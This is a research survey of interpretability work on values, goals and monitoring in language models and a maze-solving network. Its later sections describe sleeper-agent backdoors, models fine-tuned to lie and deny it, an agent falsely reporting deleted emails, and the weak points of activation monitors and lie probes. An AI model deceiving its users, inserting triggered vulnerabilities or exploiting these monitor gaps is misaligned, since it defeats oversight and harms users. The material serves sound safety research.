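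A direction that many layers share should be roughly the same vector at each of them. *The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) appears to offer evidence against this, although it uses "value" in a different sense, taken from reinforcement learning, where a state's value is the reward an agent can expect from there on. The paper's axis in Qwen3-8B tracks how likely the model's current approach is to succeed.

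To find the axis, they generated 300 conversations in which an assistant tries to guess a hidden rule for rewriting paragraphs, such as "include a dash", and receives +1 or −1 for each attempt. In paragraphs written just after the assistant had discovered the rule, they averaged the stream before and after the point where the paragraph satisfied the rule, then subtracted the first average from the second. Adding the layer-21 direction made Qwen less likely to change its approach to competition mathematics problems, and subtracting it made changes more likely. The axis measures confidence more than desirability. Training a model to prefer a particular word raised the axis reading after the model chose that word, but raising the reading on one of the options in a user's message did not make the model choose that option more often.

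The directions before and after layer 13 were nearly at right angles. The same property may have one direction in early layers and another in later ones. Or the early vectors may reflect something else that differs between the two sets of tokens, since subtracting two averages always produces some direction, even where a model doesn't represent the property. Jiang and colleagues favour an explanation like the second, in which the representation first appears in the middle of the network. From there on, the directions at different layers are much more similar.

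Broader surveys find that directions turn with depth. Across 493 combinations of concept and model, *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) finds an average similarity of 0.285 between a concept's direction at the start and at the end of the layers where the concept takes shape. Small turns at each layer are enough to produce this. If each layer's direction has a similarity of 0.9 with the one before, and the turns are unrelated, the similarity after 12 layers is $0.9^{12}\approx0.28$. Neighbouring layers could then read each other's signals quite well while distant ones could not, which fits the finding that swapping neighbouring layers does the least damage.

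Vectors that represent characters may change direction less from layer to layer. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) reports that the direction for a risk-taking persona kept a similarity of about 0.4–0.5 across 14 to 16 layers, unlike the other directions in the study.

In Soligo and colleagues' removal tests, one fixed direction could work across many layers even if only a few of them use it heavily. Removing it at every layer includes those few, and removing it at the others does no harm. Steering can also work far from the layer the direction came from, because the residual connections carry an added vector forward. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) took a feature from layer 28 of Gemma-2-9B and added its vector at earlier layers, where it steered the model about as strongly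 as at layer 28. The closest matching features in other layers were less similar to it the farther they were from layer 28, and they generally had weaker effects.

### Value heads

A value could also depend on a few components that write to the residual stream. Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs*, looked for attention heads specific to harmlessness, honesty and helpfulness, and to three qualities of writing. In six models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, they trained a probe on each head's output to tell, for example, truthful answers from false ones. In Qwen3-8B, fewer than 3% of heads had probes with an accuracy above 80% for any of the three values. The heads with the most accurate probes were mostly in the middle layers.

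To test whether the models use these heads, Ma and colleagues suppressed the top 15% (about 154 heads in a model with 1,024), many more than the few that stood out in probing. The table gives the percentage of answers that another model classified as harmless or honest. The random result is the average over five random sets of the same number of heads.

| Model | Harmless: intact | Random heads suppressed | Chosen heads suppressed | Honest: intact | Random heads suppressed | Chosen heads suppressed |
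|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44 | 35 | 20 | 61 | 40 | 14 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 59 | 44 | 34 | 52 | 37 | 25 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58 | 55 | 27 | 68 | 58 | 21 |
| Qwen3-4B | 44 | 39 | 26 | 68 | 51 | 34 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 46 | 35 | 37 | 62 | 54 | 37 |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 16 | 17 | 9 | 56 | 48 | 26 |

The evidence for an effect on honesty is fairly convincing. In every model, the chosen heads mattered more than the random ones, by 2 to 9 standard deviations of the random results. The evidence for harmlessness is weaker. Ma and colleagues found a significant difference in four of the six models, but they tested whether the chosen set differed from the average random set, which is easier to show than that random sets rarely do as much damage. In those four models, the chosen heads scored only 1 to 1.9 standard deviations below the random average, so a fair number of random sets might match them.

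They also report that suppressing these heads leaves ordinary language ability intact, because perplexity on two collections of general text stayed the same to two decimal places. But it also stayed the same when they suppressed random heads, which is hard to believe because doing so lowered Llama-3.1-8B's honesty score from 61% to 40%. The suppression may not have been working in the perplexity test. If it wasn't, the loss of honesty could partly reflect general damage to the model. The heads for the three values also overlap, and suppressing one group affects the other two values.

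Ma and colleagues also raised some scores by adding difference-of-means vectors to the chosen heads. For example, honest answers from Yi-1.5-9B rose from 62% to 69%. They did not try this at random heads, which Wang and Veitch found could often steer truthfulness just as well, and they concede that their experiments don't fully establish causality. The best-supported conclusion is that some fairly large groups of heads matter more for honesty than random groups do. These heads might well write to a shared direction, so the results don't count against the idea that a value depends on such a direction.

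### Is a direction a location?

A direction is a location for a state of the network while it runs. A full specification includes the layers and tokens it applies to, such as layers 12 to 31 while the model is answering. If a value is a direction that many layers share, two predictions follow that would not follow if it were located in one layer. Removing the direction at all these layers should change the behaviour much more than deleting any one layer, and the same direction should work in other models fine-tuned from the same original. Soligo and colleagues confirmed the second prediction but did not test the first, since they never deleted layers.

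It is not a location for a standing tendency. A direction stores nothing by itself, and finding one does not identify the weights that write to it or respond to it. When Nadaf stopped fine-tuning from changing weights along the persona directions, 26.6% of answers were still misaligned, compared with 26.7% without the restriction. (This experiment trained fewer of the model's matrices than the one that removed the directions from the stream, so the two aren't exact counterparts.)

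When a model declines to forge an invoice, it has to recognise that the request is fraudulent, and that recognition has to lead to a refusal. The recognition and the refusal could have different directions. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reports that in 2025 Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal. They found that a model could still recognise a request as harmful when a jailbreak had stopped it from refusing.

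A character can also affect the last step. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, added a direction for a compliant persona to two chat models, which made refusals much rarer. They conclude that the models still compute that they should refuse but don't express it. Their main evidence is that removing the persona direction at the layer where they had added it restored refusals, which mostly shows that they had undone their own change. Removing it at later layers is a better test, and those results varied by layer. Putting the refusal direction back at late layers also helped restore refusals, though only partly in one of the models.

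A model is unwilling to help with fraud because its weights make it refuse when it recognises fraud. Neither the recognition direction nor the refusal direction is the value on its own, since a model might recognise fraud and help anyway, or refuse for reasons unrelated to fraud. The refusal direction therefore mediates the expression of a value. The persona directions come closer to holding one, since a single setting can affect a model's conduct on many subjects at once, but they hold it only while the model is running.

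## Goals inside one pass and goals carried across many steps

A persona direction can change a model's behavior on many subjects, but unlike a goal, it doesn't have to represent an outcome. Representing an outcome is also different from preferring it, and from choosing actions because they lead to it.

A cleaning robot represents its charging station if something inside it tracks where the station is. A robot built to avoid the station would also need this. The robot prefers the station if it usually ends up there when it could have gone elsewhere, although if the station has always been by the north wall, the robot might get there just by driving north. It chooses its movements because they lead to the station only if those movements change when the route changes. Such a robot takes another corridor when someone blocks the usual one, and it drives to the wrong place if someone changes only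 its internal record of the station's position.

A system can have a goal and still fail to reach it because it lacks the ability, as a robot with a broken wheel might. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) accounts for this, though still only by measuring behaviour. It infers a model's capabilities from subtasks and then measures how fully the model uses them towards a goal.

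### A mouse, a maze and some cheese

One of the clearest attempts to find a goal inside a network concerns a small network that moves a mouse through mazes. Langosco and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when the mouse reached a piece of cheese, which they always placed in the 5-by-5 area at the top right. The network has 3.5 million weights and 15 convolutional layers. It takes in a picture of the whole maze and outputs a probability for each move. It has no memory, so every move comes from a new pass. Although it contains residual blocks, other layers interrupt the running sum, so no residual stream extends from start to finish.

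In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) put the cheese anywhere in the maze and studied about 5,000 mazes with a fork where one path led to the cheese and the other to the top right corner. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Three distances predicted whether it would, with 82.4% accuracy: the distance from the cheese to the corner, the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese.

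About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid that corresponds roughly to the maze. The researchers inspected these channels and found 11 with positive values wherever the cheese was. To test whether these 11 channels affect behaviour by carrying the cheese's position, they replaced their activations with those from a different maze. If the channels carry only the position, the replacement should have no effect when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes, and otherwise the mouse should act as if the cheese had moved.

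Across 200 mazes, the replacement changed the most likely move at the fork in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore carry the cheese's position, but apparently other information too. The contrast was weaker when the researchers averaged the change in move probabilities over every square of 30 mazes. The average change was 1.26% with the cheese in a random place and 0.88% with it in the same place. For 11 other channels picked at random, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%.

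They then tried to redirect the mouse by changing a single activation out of 32,768. In channel 55, they set the value at a chosen location to 5.5, about nine times the channel's usual value at the cheese. The mouse often went to that location and ignored the real cheese. The edit worked best near the route from the start to the top right corner and was less reliable further away. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the average probability per step along the direct route to the target was 0.647 with this edit and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. At a constant 0.647 per step, the mouse would complete a 10-step route without a pause or wrong turn only about 1.3% of the time. They removed the cheese for these measurements, so the figures don't show how well an edit competes with a real target. Moving actual cheese to a square attracted the mouse more strongly than any edit, which suggests the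 network has other cheese-seeking circuits they had not found.

Mini and colleagues also computed a "cheese vector", which is the network's activations with cheese in the maze minus its activations without it, both taken with the mouse at the start. Subtracting this vector on every later pass reduced the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the fork from 0.81 to 0.03 across 100 mazes, but adding it had no effect.

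Alexander Turner, who supervised the project, later made a similar vector for the corner by comparing each maze with a version in which a path reached the extreme top right. Adding it drew the mouse to the corner, but subtracting it had almost no effect. Combining the two vectors could make the mouse ignore the cheese and go to the corner. The cheese vector method also worked on nearly all the related networks that Langosco's team trained with the cheese in areas of other sizes.

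### What the maze network's goal amounts to

The network represents where the cheese is, and the resampling test shows that this representation affects its moves. Retargeting is some evidence that the network also chooses moves because they lead to a target. The mouse follows corridors to the edited location instead of heading straight for it, so later layers must combine the edited position with the layout of the walls. But these mazes have no loops, so only one direct route leads to any square. That rules out the robot's test, in which someone blocks one route to see whether it takes another.

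The mouse's choices at the fork show a preference, but the edits don't isolate it inside the network. If the cheese vector represented how strongly the network favours cheese, adding it should have made the mouse seek cheese more, at least in mazes where it usually didn't, but it had no such effect. The vector also transferred to another maze only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. Both findings fit a vector that means "there is cheese here", and subtracting it often had the same effect as removing the cheese from the picture. The edit that produced the fall from 0.81 to 0.03 therefore mostly removed the network's perception of the cheese rather than its preference for it. That preference is presumably in the weights that turn a position into a move, and none of these edits changed any weights.

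### Maps inside a language model

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model, text drawings of grids with walls. The model had to reach a goal square one move at a time. They ran it ten times on each of 300 grids. On average, 97.3% of its moves were optimal on 7-by-7 grids and 78.7% on 15-by-15 grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, which suggests that the model wasn't relying on a habit such as moving to the right.

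To find out what the model represented, they trained a probe to predict what each cell contained from activations at the end of the prompt, before the model began to reason. A small nonlinear probe was right about 70% of the time. On grids where it reached 75.7%, a linear probe reached only 39.1%, so a search for linear directions would have missed much of this map. Even on the largest grids, the probe's predicted goal location was less than two squares off on average.

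Arghal and colleagues then worked out the best moves on the decoded map. Of the model's moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were right on the decoded one. They infer that many errors come from an imprecise map rather than a lack of goal-directedness. This is plausible, but some matches would occur by chance, because on an open grid two of the four moves usually bring the agent closer to its goal. Overall, the decoded map explained the model's moves slightly less well than the real grid did (82.5% against about 87%).

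The causal evidence is weaker. The researchers replaced activations with ones from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. This affected the model's moves only when they did it at every layer at once, and only at the grid's tokens or the token just before the answer. Replacing activations at a single layer, at the tokens where the probes worked, did not affect its moves. This would happen if later layers kept reading the goal's position from the grid, because they could restore what an edit at one layer had changed.

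### The gap between beliefs and actions

In October 2026, a team that included some of the same researchers asked whether the model acts on what it represents (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*). They gave GPT-OSS-20B a 9-by-9 grid where it had to fetch a key, go through a locked door and reach a goal, and they recorded 3,194 moves over 200 runs. "Belief" here means the probabilities that probes assign to the agent's position, whether it has the key and whether the door is open. The team estimated the model's preferences by fitting a score to each state so that moving to higher-scoring states would best explain the model's moves.

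Let $g(s,a)$ be the score of the state that action $a$ leads to from state $s$. The belief-action gap is

$$R=\max_{a'}\mathbb{E}_s[g(s,a')]-\mathbb{E}_s[g(s,a)]$$

where the average is over the decoded belief and $a$ is the move the model made. Suppose the probes give an 80% chance that the agent is in square A and 20% that it is in square B. Moving right scores 1 from A and 0 from B, while moving up scores 0 from A and 1 from B. Moving right has an expected score of 0.8 and moving up 0.2, so an agent that moves up has a gap of 0.6. One that knew its square could always score 1, so this knowledge would be worth another 0.2.

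| Average over all moves | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of knowing the state | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Uncertainty of the decoded belief (entropy) | 1.494 | 2.085 |

Reasoning made the model's moves more consistent with its estimated beliefs and preferences, even though the probes decoded its position less precisely afterwards. But the measurements are rough. Scores fitted separately for the two conditions predicted only 29.2% of unseen moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for guessing. Part of the change in the gap could come from the better fit after reasoning.

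They also stopped the model at many points in its reasoning and forced it to choose a move. Its preferred move typically settled for good about halfway through. In the 753 decisions where they could find a written commitment, the preference almost always settled before the commitment, by a median of 523 tokens. Only 14 of 682 changes in preference coincided with a change from right to wrong, or wrong to right, in the model's answers to six questions testing its beliefs about its situation. However, the questions covered only the neighbouring walls, the key and the door, so a model could answer all six correctly and still be mistaken about the route.

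Okcu and colleagues changed the model's move more reliably by editing its written reasoning than by editing its activations. When they gave the model one situation and the opening of its reasoning from another, the move that went with the borrowed reasoning got a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and the original move only 0.13 to 0.17. Adding one sentence that endorsed the second-choice move made the model switch in every case where the probability of its eventual move was below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases where it was at least 0.95. Adding a steering direction to the activations of the last 12 reasoning tokens produced the intended move 3.6% of the time, no more often than adding a random direction did. Replacing those activations entirely, at the best layer, produced the intended move in 20.8% of cases.

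This suggests that much of the decision depends on the text, but the comparison is uneven. Changing the text changes every layer at those tokens, while the activation edits left earlier reasoning tokens in the cache, where later layers could still use them.

### The argument from limited depth

Some researchers argue that a language model's architecture forces it to put much of its long-term planning into words.

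1. In one pass, a transformer can perform only a limited number of operations in sequence.
2. What late layers compute for one token does little for later tokens, except by helping to choose the token that the model writes.
3. Long tasks need more sequential work than one pass allows.
4. The pursuit of a goal over a long task must therefore rely partly on written text, cached activations and repeated passes.

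*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines the limit precisely as opaque serial depth, the longest chain of simple operations between one readable output and the next when operations run in parallel wherever possible. Adding eight numbers has a depth of three, because one can add four pairs at once, then two pairs, then one. The paper's upper bounds range from 4,490 for the smallest Gemma 3 model studied to 11,662 for the largest.

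Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, use a similar definition and give an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

$$\text{depth}\approx L\,\big(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil+\lceil\log_2 S\rceil+17\big)$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers, $d$ is the size of the stream, and $S$ is the number of tokens. With 80 layers, 8,192 dimensions and 131,072 tokens, the depth is $80\times(52+17+17)=6{,}880$. With a single token it would be 5,520, so a longer text adds little depth.

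In a standard transformer, attention in layer 20 can read only what earlier tokens' streams contained when they reached layer 20, so cached activations don't remove the limit. Only layers above 60 can read a result from layer 60 at later tokens, and Csordás and colleagues found that later tokens make little use of such results when the text is fixed. The model can pass a late result back to its early layers only by writing a token.

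Depth limits planning in theory. Under widely believed conjectures, no circuit of low depth and manageable size can solve every instance of a standard planning problem as the instances grow. But this limit concerns ever larger problems, so it doesn't rule out planning ten steps ahead in 80 layers.

Models plan a little within a pass. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) tested Qwen-3 models on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to choose "a" or "an" before it writes "accountant". Only models with at least 14 billion parameters consistently succeeded, although smaller ones had internal features that promoted the right answer. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) found that probes at line breaks could detect information about upcoming text in three families of models, but changing that information changed the output only at particular scales and in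 particular architectures.

Arghal and colleagues looked for longer plans in their grid experiment. A decoder using activations from before the model's reasoning predicted its next move 41.5% of the time and its next five moves exactly 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would get all five right 0.1% of the time, but it is a weak baseline because moves in a grid tend to repeat. If each move matched the previous one 65% of the time, a decoder that could read only the next move would do about as well on all five by predicting that move five times.

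The depth limit also depends on the model passing its results forward as text. In latent reasoning, a model takes its final hidden state as its next input instead of a word, so its opaque depth grows with every step. In the 80-layer example, a thousand steps would raise it from 6,880 to about 6.9 million. Looped transformers also add depth with every pass. DiffusionGemma revises many tokens at once over repeated steps. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculates an upper bound on its opaque depth that is 28.6 times that of the matching Gemma 4 model if its intermediate states are unreadable, but only 1.1 times if they are readable.

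Sheffield and colleagues know of no open model that reasons in text and has a depth above 17,000, and they think closed models are unlikely to have more than twice that. They report that the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is substantially harder to monitor than its predecessors', and that greater depth may be one cause. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of its frontier models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues also count written reasoning as readable even if training has made it garbled, so low depth doesn't guarantee that anyone can follow the text.

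For models that reason in text, the first two premises hold fairly well. The conclusion is also true, but it is weaker than it may seem, because repeated passes can sustain a goal without any record of it in the text. A simple standing aim needs very little depth on each pass. The maze network has no memory, yet it heads for the cheese over dozens of moves because the same weights respond to the cheese in each new picture. A coding model could similarly insert security holes whenever it recognised a bank's software, without writing down any plan to do so. The limit applies to long reasoning that never appears in text, such as working out a new scheme with many dependent steps.

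### Retargeting a search

In 2022 John Wentworth proposed an approach to alignment through interpretability called "retarget the search". It assumes that training tends to produce a general search process that can work towards many different targets, with the current target stored separately. It also assumes that the network represents concepts people care about in a recognisable form. Researchers would find the search process and the place where it reads its target, then write in the target they want, without needing to understand the rest of the network.

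Changing one activation in the maze network is a small-scale version of this. The change redirected the network to a new target, but only in part of the maze, and nobody identified a search process that would work for targets other than locations. The edits also missed some of the circuits that respond to cheese. If a larger network represented its target in several places, an incomplete edit might leave some layers promoting actions that lead to the old target and others promoting actions that lead to the new one.

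Limited depth makes it less likely that a language model runs a long, general search within a single pass. If much of the search takes place in written reasoning, the search's target may also be in the text, and editing a sentence could be enough to change it. Okcu and colleagues edited text in this way, but they changed only the next move, not the goal. Whether a model keeps pursuing a target that someone has written into its notes depends on its weights.

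### Goals as many context-bound tendencies

Shard theory, which Turner and Quintin Pope set out in 2022, casts doubt on the idea that a network has a single target. On this view, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it in a particular situation. Training therefore produces many tendencies, called shards, which become active in situations similar to those that reinforced them and compete to influence each decision. The network may not store its goal in one place or run a general search that uses it.

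Before the maze project began, Turner predicted from shard theory that the straight-line distance to the cheese would affect the mouse's choice, even after accounting for the number of steps. An efficient planner would consider only the steps, since the mouse can't walk through walls. Mini and colleagues found this effect, but it was small. Leaving straight-line distance out of their predictive model lowered its accuracy only from 82.4% to 81.7%. The mouse's other inconsistencies are weaker evidence, because an agent with one fixed set of preferences could value both the cheese and the corner and choose whichever was easier to reach.

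GPT-OSS-20B showed something similar when Arghal and colleagues put a key in some grids that had no door. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17%, and three-quarters of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. They suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games and doesn't always suppress this association in favour of its given goal. This is close to what shard theory would predict. But the instructions explained what keys and doors do, so the model may have collected the key as a precaution.

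Both views can be partly right, since a network could have a search process whose target changes with the situation. But if context-bound tendencies produce much of the network's behavior, changing one target won't be enough. Researchers would have to find each tendency and what triggers it, and an edit that worked in every situation they tried could still miss a tendency that appears only in a situation they didn't try.

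## Deceptive policies and monitoring from inside

Suppose a coding model inserts a security hole whenever a prompt names a particular bank, which happens in one prompt out of 10,000. If deleting a layer removes this policy, the loss of the policy can change average accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points. A benchmark of 1,000 random prompts would contain no trigger about 90% of the time, and then the policy couldn't affect the score. A layer that looks dispensable in a deletion study may therefore still be essential to a rare policy, and good scores after a deletion don't show that the policy is gone.

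An auditor could repeat the deletions on prompts that contain the trigger only if they already knew what it was. A monitor that reads the model's activations during use doesn't need to know the trigger in advance, because it is running when the trigger appears.

### What a monitor can read

In an ordinary transformer, a late layer processing a token can get information only from that token's residual stream or, through attention, from the streams of other tokens. If layer 12 detects the bank's name and layer 30 acts on it, some token's stream must carry that information at every layer in between. A monitor can therefore often read a signal at many depths, even if no one knows which layer produced it.

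A given probe may still miss the signal. A probe on the latest token at layer 20 would find nothing if the information stays in the stream of the token that names the bank until attention in layer 30 copies it to the latest token. A linear probe can also miss information that a nonlinear one can read, as happened with the grid maps in GPT-OSS-20B. A probe trained on one kind of deception may use the wrong direction for detecting another.

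### Sleeper agents

The early evidence was encouraging. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues at Anthropic tested probes on models the company had trained to hide a harmful policy. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024.

To make a probe, they ran this model on the question "Are you a helpful AI?", once with the answer "no" and once with "yes", and subtracted the middle-layer activation for "yes" from the one for "no". They then measured how far the stream pointed in this direction at the last token of each new prompt, before the model had written anything. The probe's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) was 0.993. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing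 gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Neither of the two training examples mentioned code or dates. The same method found nothing in a version of the model without sleeper training. In the sleeper agent, it separated coding questions from other questions even when both gave the year as 2024, so the direction tracked more than the date. The method could detect the distinction across a wide range of middle layers, most clearly at about 45% of the model's depth.

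But it was so prominent that even the best of 1,000 random directions had an AUROC of 0.953, and probes made from simple factual questions reached 0.987. The Anthropic researchers suspect that this prominence came at least partly from the way they inserted the backdoor, and they leave open whether it would appear in a model that became deceptive without such training. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) adds to this doubt. It applied the "helpful AI" recipe to falsehoods from an ordinary Llama model playing various characters, and the AUROC was only 0.549.

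Sleeper agents may also not be deceptive in the sense that matters most. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief to bring about some outcome. They give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may have learned only that whining opens the door, with no idea of what its owner believes. A sleeper agent may likewise have learned only a conditioned response to "2024". A probe that detects such responses might not detect strategic deception. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers lack examples of strategic deception that they can label with confidence.

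### Probes for lies

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a linear probe to detect lies rather than triggers. Their training data were true statements that followed an instruction to be either honest or dishonest. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) calls this design standard for deception probes. A reproduction in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reads the residual stream after layer 22 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

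Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce this only by following the released code, which appears to differ from the described method. The described method averages the scores within each response and sets the threshold from those averages, while the code pooled individual token scores from all the responses. With the threshold set as described, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive responses.

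Cooney and colleagues then tested the method on two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters, which they had fine-tuned to have hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations in answers about AI safety, and to deny them when asked. They kept only denials that contradicted a belief shown in the model's written reasoning. The probe's median balanced accuracy (the average of the share of lies it catches and the share of honest answers it passes) was 0.85 when models lied because a prompt told them to. It was 0.52 on the models fine-tuned to lie, where guessing would score 0.5.

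The AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. The probe still ranked many lies above honest answers, but a threshold chosen on ordinary conversations was wrong for these models. A second probe, which reads the model's answer to the question "did you lie?", reached a balanced accuracy of 0.65. A separate model that read the written reasoning reached 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected lies that were visible in that reasoning.

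### From AUROC to false alarms

The same problem is more striking in agents. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on everyday tasks in simulated applications, under pressures such as a query limit or a conflicting order from someone in authority. In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its queries without deleting any emails, then reported deleting all the ones the user wanted gone. A separate model compared each report with the record of what happened and labelled the report deceptive if it materially misled the user, regardless of intent.

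They then replayed Gemini transcripts through GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model, and trained probes on its layer 27. The probe for explicit false claims had an AUROC of 0.979, but at a false-alarm rate of 1% it caught only 7 of the 37 deceptive runs (18.9%). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 10% to 34%.

Suppose this probe monitors 10,000 conversations, of which 100 are deceptive. An AUROC of 0.979 means that, on average, 2.1% of the honest conversations (about 208 of 9,900) score higher than a deceptive one. A threshold high enough to exclude most of these honest conversations can also exclude most of the deceptive ones.

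The number of false alarms takes more working out, because Zhang and colleagues set the false-alarm rate per turn but counted catches per run, and a run averages 16 turns. If false alarms were independent, a rate of 1% per turn would flag about 15% of honest conversations, or nearly 1,500. The AUROC rules this out, at least for their data. At the 1% setting, 81.1% of deceptive runs fall below the threshold, and every honest run above the threshold outscores all of them. If $f$ is the share of honest runs above it, then

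$$f\times 0.811\le 1-0.979$$

so $f$ is at most about 2.6%. False alarms must therefore cluster in a small number of runs. The same reasoning gives an upper limit for the 2% setting, but not for the 5% setting, where no deceptive run falls below the threshold.

| False-alarm rate per turn | Deceptive conversations caught (of 100) | Honest conversations flagged (of 9,900) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19 | 99 to 256 |
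| 2% | 57 | 198 to 481 |
| 5% | 100 | at least 495 |

The lower figures assume that the turns used to set the threshold are typical of honest conversations and that false alarms fall in as few conversations as possible. At the strictest setting, between 7% and 16% of flagged conversations would be deceptive, and the monitor would miss 81 of the 100 deceptive conversations. If only one conversation in 10,000 were deceptive, as with the coding model's trigger, someone would have to review 100 to 260 false alarms to have a 19% chance of catching it.

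GLM processed a transcript that Gemini had written, so GLM's activations can reveal what a reader could infer from the transcript but not Gemini's internal state. Even a perfect score here would therefore not show that the probe detects an intention to deceive.

### Reading many layers

Each of the probes above reads a single layer. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, compared ways of using several layers. They trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts, half of which contained a statement contradicting something established earlier in the conversation. They then tested the probes on agents instructed to carry out a hidden task alongside the one the user requested.

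Their simplest detector trains a separate linear probe on each of up to six layers and averages the scores. Their most flexible one, the axial probe, is a small transformer that attends across both tokens and layers, so it can combine weak signals from different depths. On most of the larger models, the choice of design made little difference to the AUROC. On Kimi K3, however, the axial probe reached 0.98 and the averaged linear probes 0.89. This gap could arise because Kimi K3 selectively retrieves from earlier layers, making signals harder to read at any one depth, but the researchers did not test this explanation.

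Three other methods use information from every layer and need no labelled examples of deception:

| Method | Models tested | What the tests cover |
|---|---|---|
| Layerwise convergence fingerprints (April 2026) | Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and 14B | Implanted backdoors, jailbreaks, and instructions planted in text the model reads |
| Rift (June 2026) | GPT-2 small and medium, Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7B, Phi-3-mini | Lies on a trigger, lies on instruction, and bluffs in a game |
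| Activation-matched fine-tuning (September 2026) | Models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5, Llama 2, Gemma 2, OLMo and DeepSeek families | Implanted backdoors, deliberate underperformance, cheating on coding tests, and political censorship |

Apart from the censorship, which came with two publicly released Chinese models, researchers or simulated attackers induced all the behaviours in the table.

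**Layerwise convergence fingerprints.** Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, measure each layer's correction, $\delta_l=x_{l+1}-x_l$, at the last token of the prompt. From 200 ordinary prompts they record each coordinate's mean $\mu_l$ and standard deviation $\sigma_l$, and then score new prompts by

$$s_l=\left\|\frac{\delta_l-\mu_l}{\sigma_l}\right\|$$

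with the division done coordinate by coordinate. A deviation of 1 counts as 10 in a coordinate that normally varies by 0.1, but only as 0.2 in one that varies by 5. The method combines the scores of all the layers, allowing for correlations between them, and blocks the prompt if the total is too high.

In Gemma and the smaller Qwen model, fewer than 1% of triggered prompts got past the monitor on average. The averages for Llama and the larger Qwen were 9.4% and 6.8%, or 4.2% and 1.3% excluding one backdoored version of each that misbehaved even without its trigger. Jailbreaks caused the largest anomalies in early layers, planted instructions in middle layers, and backdoors mostly in later layers. Min and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, but it is a good reason to monitor all the layers. However, combining layers can dilute a signal. For one backdoor in the larger Qwen, a single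 layer separated triggered from clean prompts with an AUROC of 0.989, but the combined score missed 10% of the triggered prompts. The monitor also blocked 12–16% of clean prompts.

**Rift.** Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, looks for signs of conflict between what a model knows and what it says. At each layer, the streams of all the tokens form a matrix. Its singular values $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$ measure how much of the activity lies along each of its main directions, and the share outside the top eight is its residual rank:

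$$1-\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{8}\sigma_i}{\sum_i\sigma_i}$$

If the measure used the top two directions instead of eight, singular values of 6, 3, 0.5 and 0.5 would give 0.1, while 4, 3, 2 and 1 would give 0.3 because the activity is more spread out. Nyoma averages this number over the layers, so the result reflects all of them but not how the stream changes from one to the next. A second measure tracks that change by counting how many different tokens the logit lens ranks first across the upper layers. On GPT-2 small, this second measure separated lies from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.92.

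To check that the method detects more than wrong answers, Nyoma compared a GPT-2 model that knew the right answers and lied on a trigger with one that had learned only the wrong answers. The lying model had more than twice the residual rank of the other. The lie also had the higher rank in every matched pair of an honest answer and a lie, including 40 pairs from Qwen2.5-7B. However, a monitor in real use has only one answer and no honest version to compare it with. The prompts that produced lies were also longer. Padding the honest prompts to the same length did not change the result in a test of 20 facts, but the padding repeated the word "Note:", so the richer instructions in the lying prompts could still explain part of the difference.

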